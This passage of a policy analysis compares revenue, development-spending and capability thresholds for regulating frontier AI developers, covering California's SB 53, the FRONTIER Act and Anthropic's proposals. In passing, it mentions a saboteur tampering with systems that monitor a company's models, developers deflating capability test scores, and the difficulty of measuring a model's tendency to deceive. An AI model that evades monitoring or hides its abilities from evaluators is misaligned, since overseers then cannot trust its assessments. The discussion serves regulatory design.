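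The burden also depends on how long a company stays near the threshold. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in 2025 would have cut the programme's cost from 0.5 percent of its revenue to 0.04 percent. A company growing by 10 percent a year would take more than seven years to increase its revenue from $500 million to $1 billion, and the cost would be noticeable throughout. Legislators could ease the burden by phasing in the duties, as Illinois does with its audits.

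Inflation would also make the threshold stricter over time if Congress left it alone. At 3 percent a year, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Safety advocates have a related complaint about the draft. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and that only Congress could strengthen the rules once federal law had displaced the states'. If Congress also had to adjust the thresholds, the law could cover too many harmless developers and miss dangerous ones for years.

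### Who writes the rules

Exempting small firms does not answer the claim that incumbents write rules to suit themselves. The exemption's history gives that claim some support, because a regulated company helped choose the measure used in three state laws to determine which firms face the strictest rules.

Developers other than Anthropic have also tried to shape federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a federal blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...* relays a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate agreement on hold. That report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish which provisions were in dispute, so it is evidence that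 Anthropic had influence, but not that it tried to burden rivals.

The terms that most obviously suit a large developer are separate from the thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny, laboratories could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that only Commerce could seek to suspend a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal court to do so. Hashim thinks the draft reads as though Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

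Hashim says the rules would constrain the largest developers too little, whereas Sacks says they would burden smaller ones too heavily. Both could be right about a law without an exemption, since a weak audit can be a trivial expense for Anthropic and a painful one for a startup. With the revenue test, a startup would probably not need the audit, so Hashim's criticism is the stronger of the two.

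Stanciuc reports that the draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though Cimino said that states would keep their whistleblower laws. California's lower tier consists largely of the kinds of duties that would be overridden. Unless the federal lower tier replaced them, a developer with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could end up with fewer duties than it has today. That outcome would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the bill exists to suppress small rivals.

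Large developers would gain more from this override, because state rules impose the most duties on them. It would replace separate rules in California, New York and Illinois with one national set. A company could want that commercial benefit whether or not it also wanted to hold back competitors. Cimino has since promised to revise the wording so that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

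Under one proposal in Anthropic's framework, frontier developers would set up channels for reporting "model distillation attacks" to a government agency. This could directly affect smaller rivals. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a small company to catch up, so action against it could protect Anthropic's lead even though the reporting duty falls on large developers. The proposal also has a safety rationale, because a distilled copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The revenue threshold is not evidence of which motive matters more to Anthropic.

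So far, Congress has not simply accepted the company's terms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills under consideration in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. Legislators can further limit an incumbent's influence by publishing who proposed each threshold and asking an independent body to review it. California's legislators have not published who proposed the $500 million figure.

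### What incumbents give up

Supporters of the leading companies can reply that an incumbent burdens itself when it accepts duties that its rivals are exempt from. Ladder-pulling works only if the rule burdens rivals more than the incumbent, and this rule places little or no burden on a startup below the revenue threshold.

The reply proves less about motives because the cost is so small. Even a $10 million programme would cost about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so the added cost was lower still. Its closest competitors, including OpenAI and Google, are in the same tier and have the same duties, so accepting them puts Anthropic at little disadvantage against the companies it most needs to beat.

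An incumbent would sacrifice more by accepting government powers to stop a model. Anthropic would take in about $5.5 billion in 45 days at its average sales rate for the first nine months of 2026. If a suspension stopped all of those sales, a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,700 would put the expected annual loss above $2 million. A real suspension would probably stop only some sales, and Hashim argues that the draft makes the power very hard to use. The easier it is for the government to block a model, the stronger the evidence that an incumbent who supports the law is willing to bear a cost.

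Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also proposes speed limits on AI development and says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. A company that has voluntarily taken on such costs may believe the precautions are necessary, but it would also rather its competitors paid for them too. Either reason would lead it to support the same bill, so an outsider can learn more by asking whom the bill would bind and what it would cost them.

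## Would development spending or tested capability be a better measure?

A laboratory pays for researchers and chips long before it has customers, so a threshold based on development spending can catch a leading developer that a revenue test would miss. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists. Spending is therefore more useful for deciding early which companies to watch, and capability for deciding later which safeguards a model needs. A federal bill from July 2026 uses spending as its main measure but keeps a revenue floor.

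### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill keeps California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It then sorts frontier developers by their own and their affiliates' finances over the preceding 36 months.

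| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay fees |
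| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company enters a tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. Averaged over three years, the large tier's thresholds are about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending. That revenue threshold is about one-thirtieth of California's $500 million a year, so for most laboratories the spending test will determine whether they enter the tier.

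A large developer's auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework. A very large developer's verifier also judges whether the framework and other precautions are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. After each report, the company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.

The bottom tier is stricter than California's. Developers must report the theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt. The government can sue for up to $1 million per violation when any frontier developer breaks the reporting rules, with each day counted as a separate violation, whereas SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company's finances. A provisional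 order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding.

Under the bill, the figures are checked on the first day of each month, which removes most of the delay in California's test. Anthropic's revenue for 2023 and 2024 was $427 million, far above the $50 million floor, and it spent about $2.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2024. If at least $1 billion of its spending by then was for development, Anthropic would have become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training its first model above 10^26, probably Claude Opus 4. It would then have had 90 days to publish a framework. Under California's test, it would have stayed in the lower tier until January 2026, seven months after it released that model.

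Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, and changes would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, but more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, otherwise praises the bill but wants Congress to let the official lower thresholds too.

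The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, so federal spending tests could displace the states' revenue tests. That is some way off, since none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

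### What changed between June and July

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Like California, it defined a large frontier developer as one with gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, Roll Call reported. The draft also set a minimum revenue for frontier developers, which the states do not. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Every large developer would have needed a licensed verifier.

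The invented companies below have all trained a model above 10^26 operations, and their revenue and spending are steady from year to year.

| Company | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $100 million a year on AI development | No duties | Basic duties |
| $200 million in yearly revenue; $700 million a year on AI development | Basic duties | Large: framework and yearly audit |
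| $1 billion in yearly revenue; $2 billion a year on AI development | Framework and verifier | Large: framework and yearly audit |
| $3 billion in yearly revenue; $150 million a year on AI development | Framework and verifier | Basic duties |

The July bill is stricter for laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, and more lenient towards companies from other industries that have trained one large model. It also reserves the licensed verifiers for a smaller group.

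The sponsors have given only a general reason for the change. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" lets smaller innovators avoid red tape. Representative Scott Peters credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft. Neither explains what was wrong with the $500 million test, which would also have spared small companies. The June draft may have included the test simply because the sponsors started from California's SB 53. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from that bill.

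### A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and earned nothing

Suppose a laboratory has spent $1.5 billion a year on AI development for two years, has no revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent three times what the FRONTIER Act's large tier requires, but the revenue floor exempts it. It would need no framework or audit and would not have to tell the government about risks from internal use. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a report. Incident reporting and the emergency powers would still apply.

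| Rule | The laboratory's position |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Lower tier |
| June draft | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act without the revenue floor | Large: framework and yearly audit |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal, if either test is enough | Covered |

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue "or" about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California took the idea of a revenue test from this proposal, but not the spending test. The "or" could mean that passing either test is enough, or that legislators might choose one of the two. Anthropic's current position, set out in its June 2026 framework, is to cover companies that pass either a revenue test or a spending test.

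The FRONTIER Act's exemption would at least end quickly once the laboratory began to sell. If its revenue were $6 million a month from January, the total would pass $50 million in September. The check on 1 October would move it into the large tier, and its framework would be due about the end of December. Under California's rule, it could sell at that rate indefinitely and stay in the lower tier. But a laboratory that plans to sell nothing for years would stay exempt until then, and such laboratories are the main reason for preferring a spending test.

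King finds the same gap in the very large tier, where a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. He proposes covering companies that pass either test. Because the bill applies only to companies with a frontier model, joining revenue and spending with "or" would not bring in supermarkets, as joining revenue and compute would. In the large tier, however, a company would then qualify on $50 million of revenue alone. A startup that had spent $200 million and sold $60 million of services over three years would need a framework and yearly audits. Deleting the $50 million floor and keeping the $1 billion spending test would cover the laboratory without adding the startup.

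The floor seems to protect little, since the $2 million compliance programme used in earlier examples would equal 0.2 percent of the spending of a company that had just reached $1 billion.

### What counts as development spending

The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, whether the company books it as an immediate expense or a long-term investment. This seems to include the experiments and failed attempts that New York's original cost test left out. If the $139 million final run in the earlier examples were a tenth of a model's total cost, the total would be $1.39 billion and the developer would reach the spending threshold with that model alone. If it were a third, the total would be $417 million and the developer would stay in the bottom tier.

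*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow counting rules, such as those that leave out discarded versions of a model, let developers hide much of their work from regulators. The bill's broad wording avoids that problem but creates others:

- **Chips used for two purposes.** Serving customers is not on the list, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for customers must divide the cost.
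- **Buying and renting.** A laboratory that buys $1.2 billion of chips for training may pass the test on the day it pays. One that rents similar chips for $300 million a year would reach only $900 million in 36 months.
- **Free computing time.** The bill counts money "paid or incurred", so computing time donated by an investor may not count. New York's original test would have priced it at market rates.
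- **Other kinds of AI.** A carmaker's spending on self-driving software counts in full if the carmaker also trains one frontier model.
- **Affiliates.** Read literally, the bill's definition covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so it may leave out a direct parent. California's definition includes both.

The bill lists the regulations that the Commerce Department must or may write, and none covers how to count spending. Companies would at first decide this themselves, which makes a spending test less predictable than it looks.

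A fixed spending threshold also covers fewer developers as computation gets cheaper. If the $139 million run in the earlier example cost $23 million five years later, a developer that spent ten times that on the whole project would have spent $230 million, far below a $1 billion threshold.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for a spending test. They argue that regulation should target the company because some of the most serious risks do not come from any single model's properties. A foreign government might steal a training method from a developer with poor security. A saboteur on the staff might tamper with the systems that monitor the company's models. A capable AI agent that knows nothing about pathogens might become dangerous when the company combines it with a weaker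 model trained on biological data, even if neither would cause concern alone.

One argument for regulating AI companies as entities is that they resemble banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a safe financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. On this view, a widely used AI system is like the financial product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on what the company does next.

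Supervising the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their systems, so a rule that requires a report for each new model must define how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and separately before any decision likely to add substantial risk.

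Their sample trigger applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It has no revenue floor, so it would cover the $3 billion laboratory. Because plans count, a newly funded laboratory could have duties from its first year. They also describe mixed triggers that combine a compute threshold with a spending threshold, and the FRONTIER Act is close to one of these.

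They acknowledge that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries, but reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. A harder objection for them is that developers that spend less may eventually build models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They concede that supervising the largest companies would not be enough in that case and that they have no very good solution, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

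That concession matters more now than in 2025, when they expected dangerous abilities to spread "in the future". In late 2026, the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best public closed models, and some come from companies with modest revenue. A spending test identifies the companies most likely to produce a new danger first, but it is much worse at finding those that reproduce it cheaply a few months later. A high threshold would exempt those companies by design.

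### Definitions based on capability

A capability test could cover both an expensive model and a cheaper one that imitates it. In its August 2026 critique, the Center for Data Innovation asks Congress to assign the definition of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. A single federal definition would also prevent the states' definitions from diverging. CAISI currently has no regulatory power, as King points out, so Congress would have to make its definition binding.

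The European Union already uses compute to presume that a model meets a capability standard, but that standard is relative to the most advanced models. Like Hooker's moving compute threshold, it keeps the number of covered models fairly steady but lets a model drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of help with biological weapons when the best score is 60. If the best score rises to 90 two years later, the model no longer matches the leaders, but it can still give a terrorist the same help.

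A fixed standard, such as any score of 60 or more, would keep that model covered until society had better defences. It would also cover more developers every year, including some very small ones, as the ability became cheaper to reproduce. A relative standard would let lawmakers keep a promise to regulate only a handful of companies, but a fixed one is better suited to a law meant to prevent mass casualties.

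### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

Any capability threshold is circular because someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires tests. Requiring every developer to test would burden the small firms the threshold was meant to spare, but if testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid the duties by not testing.

A compute threshold breaks the circle cheaply because it reduces the number of models that need screening. Suppose, hypothetically, that a basic screening test costs $50,000 per model. Screening 10,000 models of all sizes would cost $500 million. Screening only the 103 to 306 models that the Centre for the Governance of AI expects above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 would cost between about $5 million and $15 million.

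Test results are also harder to predict than compute, because a developer may not know whether a model will pass a capability threshold until training is well advanced. Results near the threshold also vary by chance. If a model would answer 68 percent of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points:

√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.033

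The model would exceed a 70 percent threshold in roughly a quarter of such tests. The score also depends on how much time the model has for each answer and which tools it can use, so the law would have to specify those conditions and revise them as methods improved.

The most serious difficulty with a capability threshold is the incentives it could create. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on dangerous properties would reward developers for not investigating, analysing or disclosing them. The public currently learns much of what it knows about these dangers from developers' own research, so a badly designed capability test could leave the public less informed. A company could also lower its scores without hiding anything, by using weak prompts or allowing little computation per answer.

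Lawmakers can reduce this problem by having outsiders with full access run the tests, for a fee that does not depend on the result. They can also presume, much as the EU does, that a model above the compute threshold is dangerous until adequate tests show otherwise, so that developers gain nothing by refusing to test. Neither measure helps with dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would use capability triggers only with caution, point out that experts still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive.

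### Combining the measures

A layered rule would use each measure for the purpose it suits best. Training compute would determine which models outsiders test. The test results would determine which safeguards a model needs, such as stronger protection for its weights or limits on who can use it. Resources, measured by spending as well as revenue, would determine how much paperwork a developer must complete, how often auditors visit and how large its fines can be. Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter already includes the first two layers.

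The table applies such a rule to four invented developers, with testing required above 10^25 operations.

| Developer | Outside test? | Result | Safeguards | Paperwork and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: $3 billion spent, no revenue, model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Dangerous | Full | Full framework and audits; high fines |
| Startup: $60 million spent, model at 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes, with a public subsidy | Dangerous | Full | Short report; lower fines |
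| Software company: $3 billion in yearly revenue, model at 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Not dangerous | None unless the model changes | Short notice |
| University group: model at 10^23 | No | None | None | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the startup would have no duties because its model is below 10^26 operations. Even with a model above that figure, it would have only the basic duties. The bill uses all three measures, but a company's resources determine whether it needs a safety framework, and capability matters mainly for the emergency orders. A layered rule could let a company with little money fill in a shorter form without allowing its model to be less secure.

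Fines need a base other than revenue, because a fine set as a percentage of revenue would be zero for a developer that has none. If the maximum were 1 percent of three years' development spending, it would be $30 million for the laboratory and $600,000 for the startup.

The layered rule also has drawbacks. It needs a public body or licensed firms that can test well and quickly, and a slow test would hurt a startup more than a company with other products to sell. A developer must also protect a model's weights during training, before the final test results are in, so some precautions would have to apply from the start to every model likely to cross the compute threshold. Lawyers could also dispute the definitions of all three measures.

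Efficient and distilled models below the compute threshold would still escape the first layer. King suggests also counting a model as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of a set of benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses and updates. Letting either trigger suffice makes sense because a high score on a test of dangerous abilities is itself evidence of danger. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, government testers could download the weights and run the benchmarks without the developer's help, but by then anyone else could download the weights too.
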